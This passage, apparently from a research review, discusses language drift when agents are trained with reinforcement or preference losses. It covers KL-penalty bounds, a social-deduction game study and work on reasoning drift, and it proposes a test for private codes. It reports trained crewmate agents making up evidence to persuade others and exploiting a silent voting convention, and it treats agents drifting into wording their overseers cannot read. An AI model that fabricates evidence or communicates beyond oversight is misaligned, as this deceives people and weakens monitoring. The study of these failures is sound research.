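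The frozen reference in a preference loss protects messages better than a general language model does, because it is also conditioned on the request. A fluent but wrong translation is improbable under the original translator. The strength of this protection depends on $\beta$. At the optimum of the penalised reward, training multiplies the probability of any message by at most $e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and A originally writes one unreadable message in a million. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is at most about 22,000, so at most about 2% of messages can become unreadable. With $\beta=0.05$ the factor can reach 485 million, and the bound gives no protection. A DPO loss on a few thousand pairs doesn't enforce even the limit for $\beta=0.1$, since likelihood displacement can move probability to texts outside the data.

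*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive language models are to this setting. In its experiments, models with 1.5 billion parameters learned to play a game in which crewmates discuss who among them is an impostor. The loss included a penalty on the log-ratio to the original model. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward drift, but the text makes clear that a penalty was intended.) When the penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing natural language within a few rounds. The models wrote random tokens and stopped improving, so the tokens were not a useful private code.

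Training all the crewmates together caused a different failure. They sometimes learned to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke, which won almost every game against an impostor that didn't know the convention. Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by freezing one crewmate, so the others had to stay understandable to a partner that didn't change with them. The trained crewmates wrote readable messages, but they sometimes made up evidence to persuade the others.

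Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the same problem in the reasoning text of single models. They proved that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far that text can drift, while supervised training on written reasoning does limit it. In their experiments, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics, and other models tried to guess the answers from parts of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples, even at similar accuracy. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models trained from the same start with different random seeds also followed one another's reasoning less well after reward training, so their reasoning had drifted in different directions.

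Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward, and conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because their measure of drift includes the final answers and grows without limit as a model stops giving wrong answers that people sometimes give. If people answer a question correctly half of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time has drifted by 0.51, and one that is right 99% of the time has drifted by 1.61, even if its reasoning text hasn't changed. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and they haven't yet tested the theorem in experiments.

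Nobody appears to have measured drift in text messages under a joint preference loss. A simple check would be to give the trained sender's messages to the original, untrained receiver. If the messages help the trained receiver but no longer help the original one, the agents have probably started to use words in ways only they understand.
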